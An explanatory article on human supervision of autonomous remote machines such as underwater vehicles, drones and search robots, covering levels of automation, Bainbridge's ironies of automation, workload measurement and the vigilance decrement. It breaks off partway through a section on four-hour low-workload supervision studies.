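# Human oversight of autonomous systems in remote operations: how supervising a robot becomes a task of its own

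## What remote supervision is, and why automation leaves work behind

Remote supervision is the work of directing a machine that acts largely on its own while the person responsible for it is somewhere else. Underwater vehicles, drones, driverless taxis, ships and spacecraft all need it. The machine moves itself, but someone still has to give it instructions, follow its progress, make the decisions it can't and recover it when it fails. Engineers and psychologists have studied this work since the 1960s, mostly under the name of supervisory control.

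For example, an unmanned vehicle might hover beside a pipe on the seabed while its mechanical arm takes a nut off a bolt and drops it in a box. A technician on the ship above watches through a camera. She could move every joint of the arm herself, repeatedly gripping the nut, giving it half a turn, releasing it and turning the jaws back. Or she could record those movements once and give the arm's computer a rule: pull after each turn, turn again if the nut resists, and carry it to the box if it comes free. To write that rule, she has to foresee how the job might go and decide how much resistance means the nut is still attached. Once she presses a button to start the arm, her hands are free, but she still has to judge from a murky picture whether the jaws have closed on the nut. If the thread jams, the arm will go on turning until she notices.

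The technician is a supervisor, someone who is responsible for an autonomous machine but does not steer it moment by moment. Industries use many other titles for this role. Her workload is the demand the task makes on her limited attention and time. Researchers measure it through ratings, performance on a second task, or bodily signs. Her situation awareness is her knowledge of what is happening around the machine, what it means and what will happen next. If she sees the arm turning but does not realise that the nut has jammed, she has only the first part. Latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, and the term can refer to one direction or the round trip. The supervisor experiences the round trip, because she sees a command's effect only after the command has reached the machine and the picture has come back.

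### From direct control to delegation

Much of the theory comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, give a strict and a looser definition of supervisory control. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer closes the control loop. Closing the loop means sensing the result of an action and correcting the next one without human input, as the arm does when it tests whether the nut pulls free. The looser sense also includes a computer that only turns a broad command into detailed movements, or a mass of data into one readable display. A supervisor may not know which kind she is using, because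 she sees and acts through the computer in both cases.

The term "supervision" comes from an analogy with managing staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. The more capable the subordinates, the less the manager has to be involved. Sheridan and Hennessy describe the work as a cycle in which the supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary, and learns something for the next plan. Their simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger coming and holds the door. Sheridan's short undated essay *Automation* lists diagnosing problems as a separate function. Diagnosis is plainly harder when nobody can walk over and look.

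How much to hand over is a separate matter. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled submersibles, proposed ten levels that became the standard vocabulary. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, reproduces the list, which in plainer words runs like this:

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
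| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always reports |
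| 8 | The computer acts, and reports if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer acts, and reports only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | The computer acts without reference to the person |

For a distant supervisor, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. Up to level 5 the machine does nothing without her approval, whereas at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the plan in time. Latency can also raise a machine's level without anyone deciding to raise it. Suppose the machine announces a plan and waits for a time W before acting. The announcement takes a one-way latency L to reach her, she needs a time R to read it and decide, and her veto takes another L to get back. She can veto the plan only if 2L + R is shorter than W. With a window of 30 seconds and a one-way latency of 10 seconds, she has 10 seconds to read and decide. With a one-way latency of 15 seconds she has no time, so the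 machine is in practice operating at level 7.

Two more terms apply to road vehicles. In remote driving, a person at a distance steers, brakes and accelerates the vehicle directly. In remote assistance, the person gives information or advice and the vehicle decides how to act on it. For example, when a lane is blocked, the car may send a request to pass on the left. If the supervisor approves, the car controls the timing and steering. Remote assistance does not fit the ladder well, because the ladder only includes advice from the computer to the person. Under full delegation, the person sets a goal and receives a result.

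Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects more fundamentally that a single ladder makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He puts the two on separate axes. A surgical robot can be high on both because it automates a great deal and gives the surgeon finer control, while an airbag is highly automated but leaves no time for human control. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected, and a 2012 report for the US Defense Science Board called the levels unproductive as a basis for a development roadmap. Later work, some of it by Sheridan, split the ladder into the stages of acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A survey submarine might sort its own sonar images but leave a person to choose where to look next. *Driving Into the Future* traces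 much of the thinking behind the levels now used for automated cars back to Sheridan, and criticises them while granting that they have some use. Levels like these make it easy to state who decides, but they don't measure how much work is left for the person. A level 7 machine that reports to someone every minute may tire them more than a level 5 machine that prompts them twice a day.

### Distance, delay and isolation

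In remote operation, a supervisor is separated from the machine, or a crew is separated from its outside support, so help is late or absent. This definition covers three conditions with different remedies.

Because of the distance, the supervisor cannot directly see or feel the machine's surroundings. Even if the technician above the seabed has a cable that carries pictures almost instantly and an expert beside her, she cannot feel the thread bind, hear the motor strain, or lean over to look behind the pipe. More cameras and a force sensor would help her.

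Delay means information and commands arrive late. In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank considered a submersible with no cable that sent video or sonar pictures by slow scan. The operator at the surface always saw an old picture, which a sharper camera would not fix. Verplank proposed overlaying the picture with a predictor, a computed display of where the vehicle should be by now. In his simulations, people using the predictor controlled the vehicle well under conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

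Isolation means having no colleague or expert to call. A technician alone on a boat, out of radio contact, might have the vehicle on deck with one thruster dead. She can see and touch the vehicle, and it responds to her commands at once, but she can't get a second opinion. A faster link to the vehicle wouldn't help her, so she has to rely on spares, manuals and earlier training.

The conditions combine in different ways. A person who assists driverless taxis from an office is far from the cars but has little communication delay and colleagues nearby. Astronauts on Mars working with a rover would be close to the machine, but their radio messages would take many minutes to reach any expert.

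### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation does not remove human work. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process industries, such as chemical production and power generation, with some examples from aircraft. The person she calls the operator is a supervisor in the sense above.

Designers may see people as unreliable and inefficient, and try to remove them from the system. But designers also make errors, and these can become a major source of operating problems. Designers who automate everything they can also leave people with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are an arbitrary collection, since nobody chose them to suit a person or to fit together, and they may come with little support.

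The supervisor of an automatic system has to check that it is working and, if it is not, call someone more experienced or take over. Taking over requires physical skill, which fades without use, so a former expert who has spent her time watching may now be a beginner. It also requires knowledge of how the plant behaves, which people gain by acting on it and seeing what happens. Finally, it requires a grasp of the plant's present state, which Bainbridge called working storage and which comes close to situation awareness. Working storage consists of predictions and decisions that the person has already worked out and will need again, rather than raw readings, and it takes time to build up. People who ran plants by hand would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who has to act at once on an alarm doesn't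 have that time. Something has already gone wrong by then, so the process probably needs unusual actions from someone more skilled and less busy than average.

Watching an automated system is hard, though it sounds easier than taking over from one. Bainbridge cited vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where little happens. The system therefore needs an alarm to detect problems, and somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Requiring the supervisor to keep a log does not solve the attention problem, because people can copy down figures without taking them in.

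Bainbridge used the phrase "impossible task" for a narrower problem, that of checking a computer's decisions. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person can, weighing more factors and applying the criteria more exactly. The supervisor therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough for these decisions, the supervisor has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting them. Bainbridge described the wider problem as a paradox in which automation gives the supervisor a job that only someone in continuous control of the process could do. The job is also boring but responsible, and offers no chance to acquire the qualities that the responsibility requires. Bainbridge knew of one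 plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop staff from switching the process to manual.

She did offer remedies, and most of them have a cost that she pointed out herself:

- Alarms should cover rare events that need quick notice, if necessary with alarms on the alarms, although a wall of flashing lights confuses people.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously. One that quietly compensates for a growing fault hides the trend until it is past controlling.
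- Where a person must follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should decide by methods and at a speed that she can follow, even if those are not the most efficient.
- Supervisors should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Training for unknown faults has to teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of.
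- Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if designers cannot achieve that and the cost of failure is unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

She rejected the popular idea of keeping people alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would then stop trusting it. The last irony on her list is that the most successful automated systems, which hardly ever need a human operator, may need the greatest investment in training one.

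*Ironies of Automation* is five pages long and contains no original experiment. Laboratory research supports its claim that people's ability to keep watch is limited, but its suggestion that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand was only a worry at the time. Its claims are best read separately, since some can be wrong without undermining the rest.

### Machines that can stop or ask for help

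The demand for instant takeover is the claim most tied to the plants and aircraft of 1983. Bainbridge herself made an exception for processes that can be shut down easily and with little loss, unlike an aircraft in flight, which must be stabilised. Many remote machines can be closer to such processes because they have a fallback state, a safe condition that the machine reaches by itself when help or contact fails. A car pulls over, an underwater vehicle surfaces, and a drone flies back to base. With a good fallback state, the supervisor has minutes or hours where the plant operator had seconds, so fast reactions matter much less. This holds only if stopping is in fact easy and causes little loss. A car that halts across a tram line or a submarine that comes up under ice creates a new emergency, and someone still has to retrieve it.

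A supervisor does not have to watch a machine constantly if it signals when it needs help. But it can signal only trouble that it detects, so Bainbridge's question of who notices a failed alarm remains open. The knowledge problem gets worse, because a supervisor who answers a call from one vehicle among many lacks even the rough idea of its state that an operator gets from sitting beside a process all night. The vehicle's report therefore has to replace that half hour in the control room.

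Whether the supervisor's task is impossible depends on why the machine is there. Bainbridge assumed that it had replaced people because it made better decisions. A robot on the seabed may instead be there because sending a diver is dangerous and expensive, and its judgement may be poor. Its supervisor can see that it is about to make a bad mistake if the picture reaches her in time. Sheridan and Hennessy reported in 1984 the prevailing belief that, for most complex processes, people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine circumstances. A human check is useful to the extent that this still holds for a given machine. As machines come to outdo their supervisors in judgement too, Bainbridge's point applies again in full.

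Supervisors of vehicles that nobody has ever steered by hand have no manual steering skill to lose, but they still cannot be novices. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, restate the reason: an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and would be useless if she had to take over. They go further than Bainbridge and argue that most systems work only because people adjust what they do to fill the gaps designers left. On this view, a supervisor who only follows a script cannot make the adjustments she is there to make.

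The case for continued supervision assumes that automation makes errors, an assumption *Automating the practice of science* makes explicit; flawless automation would need no oversight. Bainbridge expected people to stay for other reasons as well, because some modes of operation are not worth the cost of automating and because the public will not accept a high-risk system with no human in it. Shneiderman quotes a "law" from the roboticist Robin Murphy, that every deployed robot falls short of the autonomy its makers aimed for, and that the shortfall leaves it badly equipped to coordinate with the people who must deal with the problem. In shipping, *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports that the effects Bainbridge described persist in modern designs. Supervision may eventually become unnecessary, but the burden of proof is on anyone who leaves it out of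 a budget because the machine is autonomous.

### Tool or teammate

Researchers disagree about what to call the machine, and the disagreement affects what supervisors expect from it. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) explain the case for "teammate" by comparing two aircraft systems. A pilot readily trusts her life to an autopilot because its function is rigid and easy to verify. The same pilot would recoil from a dangerous mission on which an autonomous drone had replaced her wingman. She would want to know whether the drone understood the threats as she did, would help when she needed it, and could communicate with her fast enough. They use "tool" for a machine that does a predictable job, and "teammate" for one that adapts and shares goals with a person, where the two depend on each other.

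*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) sets four requirements for joint activity. The parties must agree, if only tacitly, to work together, be able to predict each other, be able to redirect each other, and maintain common ground, meaning shared knowledge and assumptions. Meeting these requirements takes time and energy, even among people. During an army exercise that the researchers observed, an important event appeared on a shared display, and the brigade commander telephoned a staff member to make sure he had seen it, because the display didn't show whether he had. The researchers judged that no automation then existing or foreseeable could enter fully into an agreement to work together. Their example of a poor team player is an autopilot that compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it nears the limit of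 what it can correct, which is the hidden failure that Bainbridge had warned about.

Shneiderman rejects the idea that computers are teammates. He argues that designers who think of them that way imitate human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do differently, and blur who is responsible. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) describes the metaphors he offers instead, including the "tele-bot", a remote machine that stays under human authority through continuous, high-fidelity feedback. That metaphor suits the technician with a good cable, but a supervisor who gets one old picture at a time doesn't have that kind of feedback.

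McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, reviews replies to the view that machines are tools, not teammates. Critics say that defenders of this view wrongly assume a teammate must be human, although search dogs work in teams. They add that the usual examples, such as cameras and satellite navigation, are too simple to show much about complex work. A third camp uses neither "tool" nor "teammate" and measures how well people and machines perform together. McCarthy agrees with this camp about measurement, finds the teammate metaphor persuasive within its approach, and warns that users will probably treat machines as teammates whatever designers call them.

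The research literature uses the word "team" loosely. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams by how the members worked together. In the largest group, 18 studies or about a third, one AI advised one person who made the final decision, and many people would call such an AI a tool. Little of this work concerns remote operation. Of the 54 studies in those papers, 43 had everyone in the same place and only seven had the team fully dispersed. Findings about human-AI teams may therefore not carry over to a supervisor whose machine is out of sight.

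*Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes an earlier simulation in which teams flew a remotely piloted reconnaissance aircraft. Teams with a synthetic pilot did about as well as inexperienced all-human teams, and teams with an experienced human pilot did best. The synthetic pilot did not anticipate what its human teammates needed to know, and they seemed to respond by anticipating less themselves. Those teams asked for information more than they volunteered it.

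## List the work that supervision adds

Even a robot called autonomous creates work for people. Anyone planning to use one should list that work before comparing the robot with a person doing the job by hand, because the robot's running time includes little of it.

### The inventory

The table lists eight kinds of work that supervision can add to any remote operation, with an example of each for a crew that uses a cable-free underwater vehicle to survey a pipeline.

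| Work | Example |
|---|---|
| Briefing the machine | Enter the route, the depth limits and what to do if contact fails |
| Checking its plan | Look over the computed path for wrecks, nets and battery life |
| Monitoring | Follow its position, battery and fault messages |
| Interpreting odd behaviour | Work out why it has circled the same spot for five minutes |
| Answering requests | Decide whether it should go round an obstacle or skip that stretch |
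| Recovering it | Send new orders, or take a boat out and fetch it |
| Coordinating with other people | Warn nearby vessels, book the deck crane, hand over to the next watch |
| Reviewing the results | Go through the pictures, throw out false alarms, order a second pass |

Briefing and review are the easiest to schedule, since the planner knows when they will happen. Requests, odd behaviour and breakdowns come at unpredictable times. In *Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction*, Fong, Kaber and colleagues use "intervention" only for unplanned contact, and suggest recording how often interventions happen, how long they last and whether they work. They also describe a simple ratio of human time to robot time. If a person spends five minutes entering a route and the robot then drives for an hour, the ratio is 1:12. The ratio is accurate only if it includes all the human work, and this one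 includes only entering the route. If someone then spends two hours going through the robot's pictures, people have put in more than twice as much time as the robot.

Recovery also takes longer than the repair. Fong and colleagues split the response to a call for help into the time it takes for the request to arrive, for the supervisor to notice it, for her to understand the situation and make a plan, and for the plan to be carried out. A better link shortens the first part and a louder alarm shortens the second, but neither helps her understand a scene she cannot visit. She may also need someone else to do the repair. A vehicle with rope around its propeller needs a mechanic and a boat, and the list of added work should include their hours.

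### Working out the net time

An invented example shows how these items add up. A job takes a person 60 minutes by hand. A robot can do it instead, but someone has to spend 15 minutes briefing it, 12 minutes on checks while it works and 10 minutes reviewing the result. One run in four fails and needs a 60-minute rescue, which includes finishing the job. The expected human time per run is:

15 + 12 + 10 + (¼ × 60) = 52 minutes

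The robot saves eight minutes. If one run in two needs a rescue, the total is 67 minutes and the robot costs more than it saves. In general, if the job takes H minutes by hand, and briefing, checks and review take B, C and R, a robot that fails in a proportion p of its runs and takes F minutes to rescue will save time only if

p < (H − B − C − R) / F

Here that is 23/60, so the robot stops being worth its keep once it fails in more than about 38% of runs.

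Improving reliability is only one way for a planner to save time. Cutting the failure rate from one run in four to one in five saves three minutes a run, while halving the checks saves six. Using the same briefing for five runs saves more than either, because it cuts briefing time from 15 minutes a run to three and brings the total down to 40 minutes. The case for using a vehicle is therefore much stronger if it surveys the same pipeline every month than if it goes somewhere new each time.

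The example also rests on two assumptions that favor the robot. The first is that the supervisor can do other things while the robot works. If the run lasts an hour and she has to watch all of it, those 60 minutes replace the 12 minutes of checks and the total rises to 100 minutes. The second is that a rescue gets the job done. If a rescue brings the robot home but somebody still has to do the job by hand, even the robot that fails one run in four requires 67 minutes of human work.

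Interruptions need their own line in the list. Suppose the robot sends two requests per run, each takes two minutes to answer, and the supervisor needs three minutes after each one to get back into her other work. That adds ten minutes, which brings the total to 62 and eliminates the saving. Only four of those ten minutes would appear in a log of the robot's calls. The supervisor also doesn't choose when the calls come. Bainbridge cites a comment by Ephrath and Young, who studied pilots, that people take time to switch between activities such as monitoring and controlling even when they choose when to switch.

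An average is also a poor basis for a rota. In the original example, three runs take 37 minutes of human time and the fourth takes 97, so no run takes the average of 52. The bad runs determine how much slack the supervisor needs and limit how many machines she can look after at once. Where the robot replaces a diver, though, 67 minutes at a desk may be worthwhile to avoid 60 minutes underwater.

The sum counts all minutes equally, but some of them delay other people. Aerospace engineers have a method for finding these minutes before anyone builds the robot. They list every action in a job, along with the tools and information it needs, and decide which person or robot will do it. A computer program then simulates the job. Whenever a robot performs an action that a person remains responsible for, the program adds supervision, which is either monitoring during the action or a command before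 it and a confirmation after it. The program also adds the trips that people and robots make to fetch tools. The supervision is needed even if the robot makes no mistakes, because someone has to answer for what it does.

The engineers' test case was a simulated repair to the outside of a spacecraft by two astronauts, a humanoid robot, a robot arm and a free-flying robot, with mission control in support. When the astronaut outside had to control the arm by hand and monitor it, the other inspections had to wait for her and the job took 1 hour 26 minutes. When she gave the arm a command and confirmed the result afterwards, the same division of labour took 1 hour 3 minutes. Another plan, which allowed more work to be done in parallel, took 1 hour 11 minutes and required the most tool handovers and the most movement. The simulation involved no real people and counted actions without estimating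 how hard they were, so it is useful for finding bottlenecks early but can't show whether the astronaut would be exhausted.

### Measuring workload

Two supervisors can each spend 12 minutes on checks and have very different experiences if one glances at a green light and the other tries to interpret blurred sonar. Researchers have three main ways to measure this difference, and each misses part of it.

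The most common way to measure workload is to ask the person who did the task. The Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is a questionnaire that Sandra Hart developed at NASA in the 1980s. After a task, the person rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as her own performance, effort and frustration. In the full procedure, she also picks, from each of the 15 possible pairs of scales, the one that contributed more to her workload. Each scale's weight is the number of times she picks it, and the score is the weighted average of her ratings, from 0 to 100. If she rates mental demand at 80 and picks it five times, it adds 80 × 5/15, or about 27 points, to the score.

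A single score at the end of a watch cannot show a two-minute peak in workload. Ratings also respond to some kinds of load more than others. *Why Do Performance and Subjective Workload Measures Dissociate?* (Yeh and Wickens, 1984) reports three experiments in which ratings depended more on how many tasks people were doing than on whether those tasks competed for the same mental resources. A supervisor with two jobs that both need her eyes might therefore give a moderate rating while missing things on both screens. Yeh and Wickens also found that conditions that lead people to put in more effort can improve performance and raise ratings together, so a high score does not always indicate a problem. The questionnaire is popular, but according to its entry in the HRI Scale Database, *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), it meets 38% of the guidelines for developing a scale used by this university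 catalogue of questionnaires for research on people and robots.

A second method is to give the person a small extra task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If she responds more slowly, she presumably has less attention to spare. The result can depend heavily on which extra task is used. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on how people detect failures, describes experiments by Wickens and Kessel in which people either tracked a moving target by hand or monitored an automatic system that tracked it, and had to notice when the system failed. Mental arithmetic made the people who were monitoring worse at noticing failures, while a second tracking task did not. For people tracking by hand, it was the second tracking task that made them worse. An experimenter who had given the people monitoring only the tracking task could have concluded that monitoring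 took no effort. Wickens and Kessel concluded that automation does not necessarily reduce a person's workload and may just move it from the hands to perception and thought.

In *Managing workload in human–robot interaction*, Prewett, Johnson and colleagues (2010) review experiments and warn that answering text messages from a robot may interfere with talking to colleagues, since both use language. Researchers will miss this unless they measure the conversation or the response times to the messages. In live operations, an extra task is also a distraction in its own right.

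Sensors can follow a supervisor's heart rate, blinking or skin conductance (which rises with slight sweating) throughout a watch without asking her anything. But skin conductance reflects general arousal, which can come from being busy, frightened or annoyed. People also differ so much that researchers usually have to compare each person with her own baseline.

The three methods often disagree, though they ought to agree if workload were one quantity. Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) argue in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* that this disagreement casts doubt on whether a single thing called workload underlies conscious experience, bodily state and performance. A planner can leave that question open, but she does need to avoid treating one number as a full measure of the demands on the operator. For example, an operator can keep her performance steady by trying harder,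 and until she tires, the strain shows only in her ratings.

### When supervision adds work and when it removes it

The best-known claim that checking a machine can take more work than the machine saves is based on weak evidence. Bainbridge reports a 1980 study by A. R. Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer aid than without one, because people still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer's decisions added to their workload. Her source was a talk at a NATO symposium in Denmark, and she doesn't describe the task or give any figures. The explanation is still believable, because people who can check a decision only by making it again do all the original work and then have to compare the two results.

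Three years earlier, Ephrath and Curry (1977) had found a case where automation did reduce workload. For *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, they had pilots land in a simulator in very poor visibility. According to Gawron, the 15 pilots were all professionals, and the autopilot controlled both axes of the flight path, one or neither. The experimenters measured workload by how fast the pilots reacted to an unrelated signal. Workload was lowest when the pilots only monitored the autopilot and highest when they flew by hand. Gawron's review reverses this result. The pilots also noticed a failure sooner on an axis that the autopilot was flying. Holding an aircraft on its path in gusty wind is continuous work, and the autopilot took it over without requiring the pilots to approve each correction.

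In Bainbridge's account, Ephrath and Young found that people did better by hand when they controlled a single thing, but better with an autopilot in the complex setting of a cockpit simulator. Bainbridge inferred that aids help most when workload is high. People do not always use them that way. She quotes the researcher H. W. Sinaiko's observation that people let a computer do most of the work of assigning tasks when loads were light, and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy.

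*Design and Evaluation of a Touchscreen-Based Teleoperation Interface for Robotic Manipulators* (García Cárdenas, Kenan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that supervision can be easier than control. Twenty volunteers in Bristol used a robot arm in Genoa to wipe a surface, as nuclear workers do when they swab for contamination. The round-trip latency was under 100 milliseconds. Each volunteer did the job with a joystick, by guiding the arm with a finger on a touchscreen, and by clicking once and supervising while the arm played back the movement. The average NASA-TLX workload score was 52 with the joystick, 43 with the touchscreen and 31 with the single click. Bodily signs also suggested a lower workload as control passed to the robot, with fewer spikes in skin conductance and more blinking. An index that combined these signs with facial temperature had a correlation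 of 0.71 with the workload ratings, higher than the general literature would lead one to expect.

The drop from 52 to 31 is large, but it covers only one part of the inventory. The arm could play back the movement because the task was fixed and known in advance. The volunteers did not have to record the path, decide where to swab or rescue a stuck arm. García Cárdenas and colleagues call the one-click condition a lower bound on mental load and not something a nuclear site could use, since real decontamination requires decisions along the way. In the invented example, this would amount to measuring the 12 minutes of checks but not the briefing or the rescues.

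A field experiment in Australia tested something closer to the supervisor's full job. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) studied 16 search missions based on a contest in which robots explore tunnels and caves to find objects such as ropes, drills and dummies standing in for survivors. They first analysed the logs of four one-hour runs in natural caves. In total, the supervisor (the "operator" in the study) had steered robots directly for less than nine minutes, which suggested that the robots might manage alone.

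The researchers then ran 12 missions of 30 minutes on an outdoor course, each with three or four ground robots and 16 hidden objects. Two highly experienced supervisors took turns. In half the missions the supervisor could redirect or steer the robots, and in the other half he had to leave their movements alone. The teams found 90 of 96 objects when the supervisor could intervene and 81 when he could not. They also covered about a tenth more ground with intervention allowed, and had two safety stops instead of three, a difference too small to mean much. Much of the advantage came from particular spots, such as a narrow gap on one course that the robots could not get past until a supervisor got them through. On the last course, the robots found all 16 objects about four minutes sooner when the supervisor could not intervene.

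Those nine extra objects came with more work for the supervisors. Both rated mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they could intervene, although they steered the robots for an average of about two minutes per mission. The robots spent 70% of the mission time following the supervisor's directions, so he had to keep deciding where to send them and whether to step in. The robots' reports also waited longer. When a robot reported a possible find, a supervisor took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at the picture if he could intervene, and 1 minute 8 seconds if he could not. Part of that gap may come from the order of the missions, since each supervisor did the run with intervention first and then repeated the same layout without it. Supervisors could lose focus in the missions without intervention too, and one admitted that he had sent in some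 reports late because he was "distracted by robots doing cool things".

Even the missions under "full autonomy" needed people. The robots' detectors gave so many false alarms that the supervisor had to review every find before submitting it, and a safety observer followed each robot with an emergency stop. The supervisors also had to interpret what the robots were doing. Both had done about 100 runs, yet according to the interviews, the robots' choices were not always clear even when the results were good. One supervisor said that he had no way of knowing about a motor fault until he checked that robot and saw that it had not moved. An alert should report such faults, so that he can spend a moment reading it instead of regularly inspecting every robot.

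The search missions and the robot arm study seem to conflict because they compared different things. García Cárdenas and colleagues found that supervising a robot was easier than steering it. Robinson and colleagues compared a supervisor who could step in with one who could not, and found that being able to step in meant more work and slightly better results. This fits Yeh and Wickens's finding that effort can raise workload ratings and performance together. The search study did not test steering all the robots by hand for half an hour, which would probably have been the most tiring arrangement.

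Supervision is most likely to save work when the machine takes over something continuous and demanding and the person can judge the result without redoing it. The volunteers in Bristol could see whether the arm was covering the surface. Ephrath's subjects apparently had to reach their own decision before they could judge the computer's. The search supervisors were in between, because the robots did nearly all the driving but a person still had to look at every picture. Prewett and colleagues expect this pattern in general, because automation mainly reduces the number of actions a person has to take, while better displays do more to reduce the effort of seeing and understanding.

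More automation is therefore not always the best choice. Bergeron's *General Aviation Single Pilot IFR Autopilot Study* compared five levels of autopilot, from none to full guidance in both axes, in a simulator with pilots flying alone on instruments. The largest relative reduction in workload came from heading select, a modest function that turns the aircraft to a compass heading the pilot has set and holds it there. For a survey robot that already drives well, the equivalent might be software that sorts the pictures.

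## Choose between constant watching and waiting for a call

A planner can cut monitoring more than any other item in the inventory, because nobody has to watch a machine that reliably calls for help. The planner can arrange monitoring in three ways. A supervisor can watch the machine continuously and step in when she sees something wrong. She can do other work until the machine requests help. Or the system can warn her shortly before she is likely to be needed, so that she is already watching when the difficult part begins.

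The arrangements differ in how much they rely on the machine to detect its own trouble. With continuous watching, a person does the detecting because the machine may detect very little. Waiting for a call relies on the machine to detect nearly everything that matters and stay safe until someone answers. Early warning relies on the machine, or software monitoring it, to recognise the conditions that lead to trouble before it starts. With the pipeline survey vehicle, a supervisor might follow its position and battery for the whole run, answer emails until it reports an obstacle, or get a message when it is five minutes from a known wreck.

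### Why watching wears people out

During the Second World War, radar operators missed more signals the longer they watched. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank clock face one small step each second and occasionally jumped two steps at once. Volunteers watched it for two hours and pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

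This fall in detection is called the vigilance decrement. Psychologists have since found it in many other tasks, usually within 20 to 30 minutes, and in as little as five when the task is demanding. Intensive training does not remove it, even in elite military personnel. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter about armoured vehicle crews, people are not well suited to watching for infrequent signals, particularly after disrupted sleep. A remote supervisor on a night shift may face both infrequent signals and disrupted sleep.

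Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the task is so monotonous that people's minds wander and they respond without thinking (underload), while others think watching uses up particular mental resources faster than people can restore them (overload). Helton and Russell (2015) describe these as the prevailing theories and note that some researchers have tried to combine them. Grier et al. (2003) tested the idea of mindless watching by comparing workload and stress ratings on a traditional vigilance task with ratings on a modified version that its designers had linked to absent-mindedness. If people were withdrawing effort, they should have found the work easy, but participants rated both versions as demanding and stressful. This fits an earlier study that Grier et al. cite, in which absent-minded people did as well as others on a vigilance task but rated it as more mentally demanding,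 presumably because they had to try harder.

The reason supervisors fail matters to anyone who writes a rota. A second task might help if they are bored, but it would make things worse if they are exhausted, in which case they need shorter watches and more rest. The workload findings support more rest, though a supervisor can be both bored and tired.

Another objection is that laboratory studies exaggerate the problem. Wohleber et al. (2019) summarise an argument by the psychologist Peter Hancock that the decrement comes from the design of typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of being in charge. Real workplaces may not have those features. Joel Warm and his colleagues argued instead that automation makes the decrement more likely however good the display is, because it turns active controllers into monitors. Wohleber et al. had 131 people supervise several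 simulated drones for two hours, a much richer task than watching a clock, and still found a decrement.

That result weakens Hancock's objection but doesn't establish how large the effect is at work. Laboratory tasks could even understate it, because Mackworth's volunteers had about two dozen double jumps an hour to look for, while the supervisor of a reliable machine may go for weeks without seeing a serious fault.

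### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Some of the most detailed evidence on bored supervisors comes from Mary Cummings's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For a master's thesis that Cummings supervised, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, Hart (2010) put each participant in charge of four simulated vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched a map for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones, with software doing most of the planning. Hart made the vehicles so slow that crossing the map took almost an hour, and only one new target became findable each hour. The software asked for a decision on its plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. Participants sat three to a room, with snacks, phones, magazines and a spare screen connected to the internet. Software failures spoiled nine of the 39 sessions, leaving 30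 to analyse.

The mission required people to be busy for an average of 1.9% of the time, or less than five minutes in four hours. They were in fact busy for 11.4% of the time, with little difference between the groups, even though one group received three times as many prompts as another. People made work for themselves by ordering extra searches and asking for new plans. Those who did this more found and destroyed targets faster, but they also interfered with the tracking, which the software did better when left alone.

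Hart also filmed the participants. They gave the task their full attention for 34% of the time, watched while doing something else, such as eating, for 22%, and paid it no attention for the other 44%. Full attention declined over the four hours. People who concentrated more tended to do better at finding and destroying targets, although the correlation was modest (0.37) and fell just short of statistical significance.

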